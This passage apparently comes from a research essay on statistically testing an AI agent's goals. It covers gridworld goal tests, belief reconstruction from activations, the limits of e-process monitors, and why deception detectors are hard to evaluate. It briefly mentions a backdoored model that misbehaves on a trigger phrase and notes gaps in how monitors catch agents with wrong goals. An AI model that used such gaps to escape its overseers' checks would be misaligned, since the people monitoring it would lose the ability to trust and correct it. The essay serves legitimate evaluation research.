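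The two-path design could become a proper goal test with few changes. The tester would have to place the key on a randomly chosen path, in case the agent favors one side, and record which path the agent enters first, since an erratic agent may come across the key by accident. An agent that wants only to reach the goal has no reason to prefer either path, so the tester can bet on the path at even odds, as with B against C. If the agent took the key's path in 67 of 100 independent runs, Krichevsky–Trofimov forecasts would give evidence of about 29 against "wants only to reach the goal", enough to reject it.

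Arghal and colleagues also looked for mistaken beliefs, which no value of β can represent. They trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations, then checked whether the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal in the reconstructed one. They infer that many failures come from mistaken beliefs about the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

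That is plausible, but the percentage is hard to interpret without a baseline. When the goal lies diagonally across open ground, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so even random moves would often fit the map. Arghal and colleagues explain more of the moves by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but adding positions can only increase the number of moves that count as optimal. A goal test that included such beliefs about position in the null hypothesis would have to fix the method for reconstructing them in advance. Otherwise, almost any move could be attributed to inaccurate beliefs.

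### Sequential audits and agents with known goals

None of these studies limits false rejections under continuous monitoring. *E-valuator*, the e-process monitor described at the start, limits false alarms while an agent is still working, but it tests whether the run will succeed. A clumsy agent with the right goal and a skilled agent with the wrong one can both fail, so an alarm doesn't distinguish between them. A developer who wanted to test goals with such a monitor would have to replace the hypothesis that the run will succeed with the choice probabilities of an agent pursuing the goal at every competence level.

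Checking the error rate of a goal test would be harder than checking whether a run succeeded, which a developer can usually do afterward. Counting false rejections requires many agents whose goals are known. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe the same obstacle for methods that detect deliberate deception in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Labeling an example requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals. They consider such claims difficult to make at best, and think questions about a current language model's beliefs and goals may have no definite answer. For instance, a model trained to misbehave whenever a trigger phrase appears may be pursuing a hidden aim or may only have acquired a reflex.

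Simulated agents avoid the labeling problem because the programmer chooses their goals. But the programmer also chooses how they make mistakes, so a test that rarely rejects their true goals could reject a language model's true goal too often if the model makes different kinds of mistakes.
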